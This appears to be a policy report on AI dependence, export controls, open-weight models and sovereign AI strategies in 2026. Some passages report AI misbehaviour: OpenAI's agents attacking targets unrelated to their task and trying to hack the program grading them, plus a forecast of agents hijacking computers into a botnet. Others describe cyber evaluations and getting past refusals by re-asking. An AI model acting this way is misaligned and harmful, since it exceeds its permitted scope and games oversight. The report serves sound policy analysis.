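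Hosting matters because few organisations can run the largest models themselves. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. At one byte per weight, these take up 2.8 terabytes of memory, spread across many chips. Most businesses would pay a cloud company to run K3, which makes them remote users again. The host's government can order the host to stop, but customers can switch to a host in another country and keep using the same model. Fable 5's customers could not do that in June, because every host got the model from Anthropic.

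Moonshot also keeps some influence over hosts. K3's licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with the company (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*). Beijing could tell Moonshot to refuse such agreements, although Moonshot might have to sue a host in Brazil to enforce the licence there.

Other governments can also come under pressure over a model that nobody can withdraw. In 2025 Malaysia announced what it called sovereign AI, DeepSeek's model running on Huawei chips. Sharma reports that the government retracted the announcement within a day amid American pressure.

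### China's power as a home state

Since 2023, Article 17 of China's Interim Measures on generative AI has required companies to complete a security assessment and file their algorithms before offering the public a service that could shape opinion or mobilise people. Hogue-Spears reports in *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built* that companies had filed 346 services by April 2025. The measures apply to services for the Chinese public, so they do not directly control weights that a company publishes for foreigners.

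Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the Chinese government certainly has the ability to stop an open-weight release, "whether through legal or other means". Webster infers that officials did not consider the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk.

China has benefited from open releases. Developers around the world have built Chinese models into their products, and some may go on to buy Chinese cloud services. Releasing models openly also helps companies that are short of chips, because users supply their own computing power. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will end the open releases, since the state already watches China's internet closely and the best models need expensive hardware. Webster thinks a growing cyber threat to Chinese interests is more likely to do so.

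In July, Chinese officials talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreigners' access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to the Reuters report *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026). In a speech the same month, Xi Jinping called for "open source and openness" but also for security and control.

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban exports of 14 and restrict exports of the other 26, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). How the draft would treat a model depends largely on its training data. In Chinese law, "core data" is the information most sensitive to the state, and "important data" is the next level down.

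| What a foreign user would receive | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Remote access through an API, website or app | Outside the controls |
| Weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| A new open-source release of a listed technology | Simplified licensing |
| A model trained on "important data" | Restricted |
| A model trained on "core data" | Banned |

Exporters have had to register certain transfers since 16 October, although the public consultation did not close until 15 November. On 22 October, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and could now publish models and license them abroad, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). Foreigners were already using DeepSeek's models. The government now oversees cases where a company transfers the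 technology itself or installs it on foreign servers, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

The draft therefore does not treat remote use of a model as an export, and neither did American officials until June 2026. The Chinese approach is convenient for foreign customers now, but it could increase their dependence later. If licences for publishing weights became hard to get, Chinese companies would offer their best models only as online services, which Beijing could cut off as Washington cut off Fable 5. Hogue-Spears expects China to choose monitored online access over downloadable weights once its models become dangerous enough.

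Alibaba already keeps its best model closed. It launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November without releasing the weights, Bloomberg reported, although it publishes other models in the Qwen family. The reason may be commercial rather than political. Sharma describes the free Qwen models as a way to bring customers to Alibaba's cloud business, and a closed model gives them something to pay for.

The hacking provision in China's draft export controls may matter most for future releases. It would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology for discovering software flaws, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). A strong general-purpose model can do both, so applying the ban to every model with these abilities would end open releases at the frontier. Officials have not done so yet. The weights of Z.ai's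 GLM-5.3 became public within days of the draft, and Moonshot published those of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

In July 2026, AISI measured how far open models lag behind closed ones by comparing each new open model's release date with that of the closed model that performed about as well. On 70 short cybersecurity tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On longer simulated attacks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had found a lag of six to ten months.

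A gap of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will soon repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026, one of the largest it has seen. AISI also tested only cyber skills, so an open model could be closer to the frontier in translation or further behind in biology.

A joint evaluation of Kimi K3 by the British institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, then showed how large the difference was. They published the results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's announced release date for the weights. Part of the evaluation used ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build a working attack from each of 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The model gets partial credit for steps such as crashing the program, and the highest achievement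 is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on the target.

| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Arbitrary code execution, out of 41 tasks | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step network attack | Step 17 | Step 11 | Step 28.5 |

Most of these figures come from the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The American models' ExploitBench average comes from ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*, which summarizes a South China Morning Post report. GLM-5.2's code execution result comes from The Decoder.

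K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the network attack. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models succeeded in six and seven. The evaluators still concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended business networks by itself if someone gave it initial access.

The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so their advantage over K3 may be much smaller for a criminal choosing between K3 and a public American service. A vetted security team with access to an unrestricted closed model would get more of that advantage. K3's overall cyber rating is also less certain than the other models' ratings because it is based on ExploitBench alone, while theirs use more tasks and cover more skills.

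Moonshot has since narrowed the gap. It released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October after removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. The Next Web reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, and that its predecessor scored 33 per cent. If that test is comparable to ExploitBench, K3.1 Pro performs at about the level of July's leading American models, though American developers have released stronger models since. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models in a ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis on 3 December.

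### American measures against Chinese models

K3's release prompted calls in Washington for restrictions on Chinese models. Sharma reports that the Trump administration was considering an executive order making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. It was also considering, according to Sharma, putting Moonshot on the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods and technology. Treasury Secretary Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". According to Tech Policy Press, officials presented restrictions as retaliation for distillation, which they accused Chinese developers of using to copy closed American models.

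Technology companies opposed broad restrictions in letters dated 22 and 24 July. Sharma writes that Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta joined more than 230 other companies and organisations in warning against them. A letter published by Microsoft (2026) argues that open-weight models give Americans "greater control over the technology they rely on". Foreign governments also cite control as a reason not to rely on closed American models.

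The companies also had a commercial interest in cheap models. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, reports that Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service and that the delivery company DoorDash also uses Chinese models. A ban would force such companies to switch. MacCarthy argues that other countries would also be hard to persuade to join a boycott after the June order showed that American models could become unavailable overnight.

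Congress has so far restricted only the government's own use of foreign open-weight models. In December 2025, the annual defence bill required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. Sharma doubts that a ban on downloads would be lawful, and American courts have not decided whether weights are protected speech. A rule for hosting companies would be easier to enforce because the government would deal with a few large businesses. MacCarthy suggests a milder rule that would let hosts offer any foreign open-weight model that had passed an American safety test.

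A ban on American hosting would also affect the many foreign users who rent computing power from American cloud companies. A German firm that runs Kimi through Amazon would have to move to another host, but it could keep using the same model, and it would have time to find a new host if the order gave notice. A hosting ban would therefore be less serious for foreign users than the June order was.

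*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control when they publish weights, but that export controls can still work "at the right chokepoints". Chips are an obvious candidate because they are physical objects made by a few companies, and a developer needs them before it has any weights to publish.

The Commerce Department tightened this control with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Chinese developers had been renting Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, which let them use the chips without importing them. The new rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. It also adds licence requirements for five countries, mostly in Southeast Asia, from which chips are likely to reach China,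 according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*.

Moonshot expects to slow down if it loses these chips. The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that the time between its major releases would double to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas data centres. The rule may have a smaller effect, because companies can apply for licences and some will try to evade it.

Rhodium estimates that the United States will have about six times as much AI computing power in 2027 as Chinese companies can use. Strict enforcement would raise that to twelve times if Washington also stopped smuggling and withdrew licences for selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China. Rhodium thinks a muddled compromise is more likely, partly because the administration fears Chinese retaliation. By 2030 the ratio would depend heavily on how many chips China makes itself, and even under strict enforcement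 the estimates range from five to seventeen times.

The United States can therefore delay a Chinese open-weight model without authority over its developer. A Kenyan hospital that uses Kimi would keep its current version but might wait an extra six months for the next one.

### Independence and safeguards

Open weights give users independence but weaken safeguards, because the provider cannot withdraw or change copies that users already have. A provider able to cut off a criminal's access could do the same to a hospital. After Amazon's report in June, Anthropic trained a new classifier and applied it to everyone who used Fable 5. If someone found a similar weakness in K3, Moonshot could fix its own service and publish a safer version, but existing copies would not change.

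Users can also remove many of the safeguards that come with the weights. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but AISI says that anyone with the weights can often reverse this training easily. AISI's testers didn't need to reverse it when DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few of their tasks, because they got past the refusals by asking again.

Removing dangerous material before training, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro, should last longer than training a model to refuse. A user would have to teach the model what it had missed, which takes more skill than undoing refusal training. But the reported fall from 90.5 to 81 per cent is small, so most of the ability survived. The model probably learned much of it from ordinary programming material, which no developer would want to remove.

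If open models reach a given level of hacking ability four to seven months after closed ones, organisations with early access to the closed models can use those months to fix vulnerabilities in their software. Organisations abroad benefit less when American institutions get access first, as they did with Mythos 5.

Defenders can use open weights too. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face used open-weight models to fend off the July attack by OpenAI's models. A defender with a downloaded model can keep working during a cut-off and doesn't have to send details of an attack to a foreign company.

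For most organisations, the danger of criminal misuse is a poor reason to avoid an open-weight model that is already public, because criminals can download it whether or not the organisation does. The danger is a much better argument against publishing the next model, but the developer and its home state make that decision. However, an organisation that runs the current model takes over some of the provider's work. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Moonshot warns K3 may make unexpected decisions when instructions are ambiguous, and advises setting explicit limits on what the model may do.

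### How long does the fallback last?

An open-weight model is a good fallback for ordinary work but a weaker one for the hardest security tasks. It can also cost less than a closed model. On cyber tasks that both models always solved, AISI estimated the cost at $6.12 per task for GLM-5.2 and $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6. K3 did not achieve code execution on any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, so a security team that switched to it from the best closed model in July could have lost that ability. K3.1 Pro has probably reduced that loss.

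A downloaded fallback model also falls further behind as the frontier advances. Its total lag is its lag at release plus the time since release. The table uses AISI's figures and assumes that no better open-weight model appears.

| Time since the open model's release | Distance behind the closed frontier |
|---|---|
| None | 4 to 7 months |
| 6 months | 10 to 13 months |
| 12 months | 16 to 19 months |

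The second row shows roughly where a user who relied only on Moonshot would be just before a new release, if the company kept its present pace. The third row assumes the chip rule has the full effect Moonshot fears. Users can switch to Z.ai, DeepSeek or another developer that has published something newer, so a delay at one company matters less than the table suggests. But the chip rule affects all Chinese developers, and a decision in Beijing to stop open releases could affect them all at once.

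Woodward and Rogoyski call open weights "more capable and more politically exposed" as a fallback than people commonly assume. CFG, a Brussels think tank, similarly warns that Europe would only exchange one dependency for another if it adopted Chinese models uncritically. That exchange would still have some value, because Beijing can't switch off models already released, although it can withhold new ones. Countries can also reduce the new dependency by using models from more than one country. Sharma notes that the developers of Southeast Asia's leading regional models have built on both American and Chinese open-weight models.

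An open-weight model would serve most users well through a cut-off of weeks or months, like the one in June. If the cut-off lasted for years and new open-weight releases stopped too, the effect would depend on how the model was used. A law firm could still use a 2026 model to summarise contracts in 2028, but a bank using one to defend itself would face attackers with newer models.

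## How can other countries secure access?

Countries without a frontier developer can build their own AI capacity, share capacity with other countries or bargain with the home state. The table compares the main options. The cost estimates for running and testing models come from Woodward and Rogoyski, who offer them only as orders of magnitude.

| Option | What it protects against | Cost | What the country still depends on |
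|---|---|---|---|
| Train a frontier model | Losing every foreign model | Billions of dollars, rising each year | Foreign chips |
| Run existing models at home | A sudden end to remote access | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Foreign chips and new weights |
| Test models in a national institute | Relying on another government's judgement of a model | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Developers' permission to test closed models |
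| Share a regional project | Costs too high for one country | Billions, divided among the members | Foreign chips and the other members |
| Negotiate a guarantee | A decision to cut off access | Mostly political concessions | The home state keeping its word |

### Training a frontier model

A national model as good as the best American one would give the strongest protection, but few governments could afford it. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates of hundreds of millions of dollars to train a frontier model in 2026, and projections of $1 billion to $3 billion by late 2027. Such estimates often count only the share of the chips' working life used for training, but a newcomer has to buy or rent the whole cluster. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and draws roughly 130 to 180 megawatts. Isambard-AI, the supercomputer at the centre of Britain's public AI programme,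 draws about 5 megawatts. The leading developers are now building one-gigawatt sites that cost nearly $40 billion each.

Matching an existing model's performance gets cheaper quickly, because more efficient methods alone halve the computing needed about every eight months. But the leading developers use the same methods and also spend more each year to train larger models. The cost of a leading training run has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016, and faster since 2020.

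The next table applies these two rates to a model that costs $500 million to train today. It shows how the trends diverge and is not a forecast.

| Years from now | Cost of matching today's model | Cost of a new frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 million | $500 million |
| 1 | $177 million | $1.2 billion |
| 2 | $63 million | $2.9 billion |
| 3 | $22 million | $6.9 billion |

Woodward and Rogoyski note that growth in frontier computing may be slowing as developers run short of power, capital and data. If so, the figures in the last column would rise less steeply, but a country would still have to pay again for each new generation to stay at the frontier.

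Governments have mostly settled for less capable models. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) finds that about 40 per cent of government-backed model projects now train a model from scratch, and that all of these models are far behind the frontier. SK Telecom trained South Korea's A.X K1 on at most 1,536 Nvidia chips.

Such models can still be useful for specific tasks. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a model that Switzerland trained from scratch, to translate confidential documents. CNAS reports that the adapted model translates them better than one of Meta's Llama models.

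### Running and testing models at home

Running an open-weight model on domestic machines costs far less than training one. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3, which would cost about $2 million to $3 million at the price per chip implied by the cluster figures above. Each installation serves a limited number of people, so a government would need many to supply its ministries, hospitals and power companies.

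Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store the weights themselves, because a hosting company can close its service as easily as a developer can. They also recommend that organisations use at least two suppliers, preferably from different home states, and regularly practise switching to an open-weight model. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 similarly tells US national security agencies to use diverse suppliers and keep control of the systems their missions depend on.

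Domestic data centres still need chips, and Nvidia supplies them for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects in CNAS's Sovereign AI Index. CNAS concludes that building data centres to escape American cloud companies only shifts a country's dependence to another layer of American technology. That shift can still be worthwhile. Users lose a closed model the same day Washington blocks it, but if Washington blocks chip exports, the chips a country already owns keep working while it looks for other suppliers.

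A national testing institute can tell a government which models are good enough to rely on and what dangers they bring. It cannot secure access to them, and its own access to closed models depends on the developer. In September 2026, for example, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic appears to have complied and did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model.

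Only three months before the September request, the British institute had tested Fable 5's safeguards ahead of its launch. The request delays the institute's work but does not forbid it, so the harm depends on how long the American review takes. A senior official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. Britain therefore has less time to prepare its own systems.

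### How independent are national projects?

CNAS's index shows how much governments rely on foreign companies even when they are trying to become more independent. In April 2026, when the index was published, about 70 per cent of the tracked projects disclosed a foreign partner. An August update put the share at 63 per cent. American companies take part in four-fifths of the projects with a disclosed foreign partner, so about half of all tracked projects have a disclosed American partner.

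The fall from 70 to 63 per cent suggests that governments are becoming more independent, but it could also mean that they disclose less. The percentages also count a small language model and a national supercomputer as one project each. Disclosed investment in sovereign AI is much more concentrated than the number of projects. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of it, and the ten largest spenders for about 90 per cent.

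Some of this dependence is less dangerous than it looks. Of the 25 model projects that disclose which existing model they build on, 14 use Meta's Llama. The governments already hold those weights, so the US government cannot take them back. Chinese models were largely absent before 2025 but now appear in projects in six countries, including Egypt, Singapore and the Emirates.

### The United Arab Emirates

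The United Arab Emirates has secured access by accepting American export conditions and limits on working with China. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the country has invested about $148 billion in AI at home and abroad since early 2024. The five-gigawatt campus planned under its agreement with the United States would cost around $200 billion at the price per gigawatt given above.

One of the resulting projects is Abu Dhabi's Sovereign AI Cloud, with a budget of $3.54 billion. CNAS lists the emirate's government as the owner, but the American company Oracle operates the service, which uses more than 4,000 Nvidia chips. The arrangement keeps government data in the country but gives Abu Dhabi less protection against an American order, because Washington has authority over both Oracle and Nvidia. Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) argues that with American AI exports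 in general, the buyer decides how to set up and govern its systems, while the underlying chips, frontier models and cloud services remain under American control.

The Emirates' concessions won them chips on a scale that few countries can match, but did not exempt Emirati customers from the cut-off under the June order.

The campus could give the Emirates more influence in future, because American companies that come to rely on its computing power would suffer from a dispute. But hosting American models there would bring them more firmly under American export law.

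The Emirates have also kept alternatives, including the open-weight Falcon models they developed. CNAS lists the country among those with a project built on Alibaba's Qwen, so the limits on cooperation with China evidently leave some room for Chinese models.

### The European Union

The EU is trying to end its dependence by building its own computing capacity. Its InvestAI programme aims to raise €200 billion, part of it for four or five "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 AI chips each. Together they would hold 400,000 to 500,000 chips, fewer than the roughly 550,000 already at Colossus 2, a single site belonging to Elon Musk's xAI.

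On 3 June 2026, nine days before the order against Anthropic, the European Commission proposed a wider package for technological sovereignty. It includes a second Chips Act and a Cloud and AI Development Act, which is meant to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years. Nolan reports a target of €422 billion in investment over ten years, though the Commission has not decided where the money will come from.

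The package would do little to steer government business towards European suppliers. Only about 10 per cent of public cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European standard, and the rest would stay open to everyone. Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist who leads a campaign for European technology, called the package "very feeble" and said the Commission had weakened it under American pressure.

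The gigafactories would let Europeans run large open-weight models and train much better ones than they have now. But Europe would still depend on imported chips, and its industrial electricity costs roughly twice as much as in the United States. AI Frontiers also criticised the EU for scaling down its gigafactory plans and repeatedly delaying the cloud law. It pointed out that Meta alone would invest $125 billion in 2026, but its models still trailed those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

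Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, doubts that Europe should join this race. She told Nolan that Europe should develop smaller, more efficient models, and questioned whether closing a gap of a few percentage points was worth the cost. Her argument is convincing for ordinary office work but weaker for tasks such as finding unknown software flaws, where the gap has been much larger.

### Sharing the cost

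Several countries could jointly build AI that none of them could afford alone. After the June order, Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed that the EU pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. AI Frontiers suggests following the example of the Eurofighter, a combat aircraft that several European governments bought and built together.

Countries that pool their resources to train a model share the expense but still depend on foreign chips. They may also depend on one another's governments. If five countries train a model together and a company in one of them runs it, that country's government has legal authority over the company and could restrict the other four's access. The other four would need a treaty that limits this authority and settles who gets priority when computing power is short. They could protect themselves more simply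 by each keeping a copy of the weights and enough chips to run it.

### What leverage do other countries have?

American developers depend on foreign suppliers for their chips. The Dutch company ASML is the leading maker of lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of the advanced chips. South Korean companies make much of the memory, while Japanese ones supply materials and equipment. AI Frontiers argues that the United States cannot indefinitely restrict its allies' access to models while relying on them for so much of the chip supply chain.

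These countries would find the threat hard to carry out. The US government can cut off access to a model within hours, but if the Netherlands stopped exporting lithography machines, existing chip factories would keep running and American developers might not notice a shortage for months or years. The export ban would first hurt ASML and its customers, including TSMC. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea also depend on the United States for defence. These countries' position in the supply chain is therefore more useful for negotiating terms in advance than for responding to a sudden cut-off.

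The EU had a chance to negotiate such terms in June, when Washington wanted it to join Pax Silica, an American-led alliance for building AI supply chains without China. According to Reiners, France dropped its objections after receiving informal assurances that members would not have to copy American export controls, for example on ASML's machines. Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital policy official, mainly asked for access to American chips and models. He did not get even an informal promise, but the EU joined anyway.

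Computing power may also give other countries leverage, since American developers are short of it. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay xAI, a competitor, $1.25 billion a month to rent capacity until 2029. AI Frontiers suggests Europe could make itself useful to American developers by hosting their models, but Europe would first have to overcome high energy prices and slow planning procedures.

Britain's expertise in testing helps developers learn about weaknesses before criminals find them, but it did not prevent the White House's request in September. The official who defended the request said the American review should come first "because they're American companies". Providers' interest in foreign revenue did not prevent the June order either.

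### Has any country obtained a guarantee?

Since June 2026, no country appears to have obtained a signed guarantee of access to American frontier models. India came closest. S. Krishnan, the senior official at India's technology ministry, said American officials had told him that access, "once it is provided, will not be cut off" (Seth, 2026, *US assures India over AI 'kill switch' as 'Pax Silica' expands*).

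Krishnan was describing a conversation, and he hedged, saying "I think that was an assurance". The promise also seems to cover only access India already has, so it would not help with a new model that Washington withheld from the start, as it did with GPT-5.6. Krishnan said the Americans were considering reviewing models before their release.

Other talks have produced less:

- The leaders of the G7, a group of large advanced economies, discussed a scheme for "trusted partners" in June. Reiners writes that American controls on frontier models have only tightened since.
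- Anthropic had planned to give Mythos to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported in July that this work was continuing, but that the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access.
- Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, expected allies to argue about access only in the corridors of the July summit in Ankara.
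- In November the United States and a group of Pax Silica partners signed a declaration on protecting AI technology and supply chains. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* describes its purpose as guarding against risks involving China. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* counts nine partners and mentions five working groups. Neither account mentions a promise of access.

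Woodward and Rogoyski say a useful guarantee would include published criteria for restricting a model, prior consultation, exemptions for allies and some remedy if the home state breaks the guarantee. They compare it with agreements between countries on energy and weapons supplies.

Other countries could use the American AI Exports Program to negotiate guarantees of continued service. CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026) explains that groups of American companies compete for federal support to sell bundles of chips, models and other technology abroad. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that buyers should demand these guarantees as part of the package.

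A signed guarantee of 30 days' notice would give customers time to move to another model before losing the first. In June they had no warning. A president who believed that a model threatened national security might ignore any guarantee, but breaking a signed promise to one ally would make the home state's promises to others less believable.

### Does coercion drive customers away?

Woodward and Rogoyski predict that a home state that uses its control over AI will push other countries to find alternatives, and that repeated use will speed this up. American officials have accepted a version of this argument. Reiners notes that the administration relaxed controls on selling Nvidia chips to China in 2025 because it feared that strict limits would hand the market to Huawei.

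Other countries' closest precedent is Galileo, the satellite navigation system Europe built because the United States, though an ally, might deny it GPS in a crisis. Galileo gave Europe a lasting substitute for GPS because a navigation system has a fixed purpose. But a country that matched today's best AI model would soon fall behind again unless it built one several times as expensive the next year. Customers who lose access to one frontier model can also turn to another provider, whereas GPS had few substitutes.

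The precedent also supports a more limited prediction than exit, because the countries that could afford a second satellite system added it to GPS and the rest kept using what was available. Galileo began its first services only in 2016, European receivers commonly use it together with GPS, and most countries never built a worldwide system. Russia and China had military reasons for wanting their own systems regardless of what Washington promised.

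The second precedent is encryption. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Researchers published the methods, programmers abroad wrote their own software, and American companies complained about lost sales. The government had largely dismantled the controls by 2000.

This comparison fits open-weight models well but closed ones poorly. An encryption program is small, runs on an ordinary computer and relies on published mathematics. A closed model's weights are secret, and a foreign competitor needs billions of dollars' worth of chips to produce its own model. Customers could therefore replace American encryption products much more easily than they can replace American AI. Woodward and Rogoyski add that even a control that eventually fails can do harm for months or years before it does.

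The June order is too recent to test the prediction. CNAS counted 41 new sovereign AI projects in the first half of 2026, compared with 51 in the previous six months, but its data end in June, and almost all the governments behind those projects had made their plans before the order. The numbers show that worry about dependence was already strong, and about half of the projects added since January had no disclosed foreign partner.

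### A model of sovereignty and openness

Governments also have to decide how much foreign dependence to accept. Singh and Sengupta treat this as an optimisation problem in a paper published seven months before the order. In their model, a government divides its budget among four "pillars": data, computing power, control over AI models, and fitting AI to local languages and values. Each pillar has a score from 0 to 1, with diminishing returns to spending, and the scores are combined into a sovereignty index, S.

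The government also chooses a level of openness, O, from 0 (complete isolation) to 1 (full participation in international AI). It tries to make this total as large as possible:

**W = αS + (1 − α) × g ln(1 + kO) − λpO**

- α is the weight the government gives to sovereignty compared with openness.
- g and k describe the benefits of openness, such as foreign technology and shared research. Each further step brings less than the one before.
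- p is the exposure that each unit of openness brings, and λ is how much the government minds it.

The government should open up until the benefit of the next small step equals its cost. Solving for that point gives the best level of openness:

**O\* = (1 − α)g / (λp) − 1/k**

The government chooses 0 if the result is below 0, and 1 if it is above 1. For example, suppose α = 0.5, g = 1 and k = 4, and the cost of exposure varies.

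| Cost of exposure (λp) | Best level of openness (O\*) |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0 |

An event like the June order raises a government's estimate of this cost. If the estimate doubles from 0.5 to 1, the best level of openness falls by two-thirds.

Singh and Sengupta conclude that complete isolation or full openness is rarely best and recommend "managed interdependence". The table shows that either extreme can be best, depending on the values of g, k and p, which the paper does not measure for any country. Its advice is more useful than its formula. It recommends that India keep foreign chips and research partnerships, but run sensitive public services on machines in the country, write exit terms into contracts and maintain domestic fallbacks.

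The model also adds a bonus to control over AI models, which depends on the data score multiplied by the computing score. Scores of 0.5 on both produce a bonus, while a score of 1 for data and 0 for computing produces none. So a government that buys chips without preparing data for them, or the reverse, wastes part of its money.

Several assumptions limit what a government can learn from the model about cut-offs. The harm from exposure rises in a straight line, although losing the last available supplier would hurt much more than losing the first of five. Singh and Sengupta say that a government could use a curve that gets steeper instead. Openness is a single number, so a country that relies on one American provider gets the same score as one that spreads the same amount of work over three home states. Spending on computing raises the sovereignty score even if every chip is American.

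The formula's most serious gap is that its best level of openness does not depend on what fallbacks the country has built at home. In practice, a hospital system that can switch to its own copy of an open-weight model loses less in a cut-off, so it can rely more on the best foreign model the rest of the time.

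## Does the concentration lower or raise the risk of catastrophe?

Concentration makes it easier to stop a dangerous model, but also easier for one government to misuse a powerful one. A catastrophe here means either harm on a very large scale, such as an AI-assisted biological attack, or an irreversible seizure of power. The June order showed that a provider can withdraw a closed model quickly. There is no public evidence that the withdrawal prevented serious harm, and few rules limited the officials who ordered it.

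### Why it might lower the risk

The argument depends on five premises:

1. Some frontier models can help cause a catastrophe, or soon will.
2. A provider can withdraw a closed model everywhere within hours.
3. Few governments need to act, because few countries have frontier developers.
4. Other developers take long enough to catch up for the delay to be useful.
5. The government acts when the danger is real.

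Anthropic's chief executive makes a specific case for the first premise in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei recalls that in the incident at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one executive's forecast, though it is based on a real incident.

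A recall can be fast. In June, Anthropic switched off both models less than five hours after Lutnick sent his letter, which no developer of an open-weight model could have done. But a recall only takes a model away from its users. It would not have prevented the damage OpenAI's agents did during a test, before the public had access, and it would not recover weights that a spy had already copied.

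The third premise holds for closed American models, because the US government has authority over all the leading providers. If American and Chinese models posed the same danger, both governments would have to act. Neither could recall weights that had already been published.

In the British tests, open models matched closed ones on cyber tasks after four to seven months, so a restriction can help if defenders use the delay to prepare. The Stimson Center argues that governments are neglecting this defensive work. It wants them to spend more on repairing software and strengthening networks, and notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the budget of the main civilian cybersecurity agency for 2027.

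The fifth premise has the least support. Anthropic's tests suggest that removing Fable 5 made little difference to attackers, and the government has not published any of its own. The July incidents came closer to what Amodei fears, and the White House responded to them with a voluntary accord.

### Slowing every developer at once

A government with authority over all the leading developers could also slow them down together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why the developers find this hard to do themselves. Each might prefer that they all take more time over safety, but a company that slows down alone loses customers to the others. A law can bind them all, but if the leading developers were spread over twenty countries, twenty governments would have to agree on it.

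On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the signatories of their letter, "Pacing the Frontier", included chief executives and chief scientists. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counts 1,224 signatures and stresses that the letter does not ask anyone to slow down yet.

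The letter does not define "pace". AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* takes it to mean controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability. Fortune (2026) suggests that the signatories may have chosen vague wording because of the restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI a month earlier.

Amodei has proposed the most detailed plan for using this power. In June, Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, called for a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft. It would deal with four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for a law, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats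 eye oversight*, describes:

- **Risk assessment.** A company assesses the risks whenever it starts training a frontier model or using one internally, and discloses serious incidents.
- **Outside testing.** Government agencies or organisations they license test every frontier model. The government can block a release, and also training or use inside the company, if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
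- **Embedded evaluators.** Outside experts get roughly the same access as employees to a company's safety practices.
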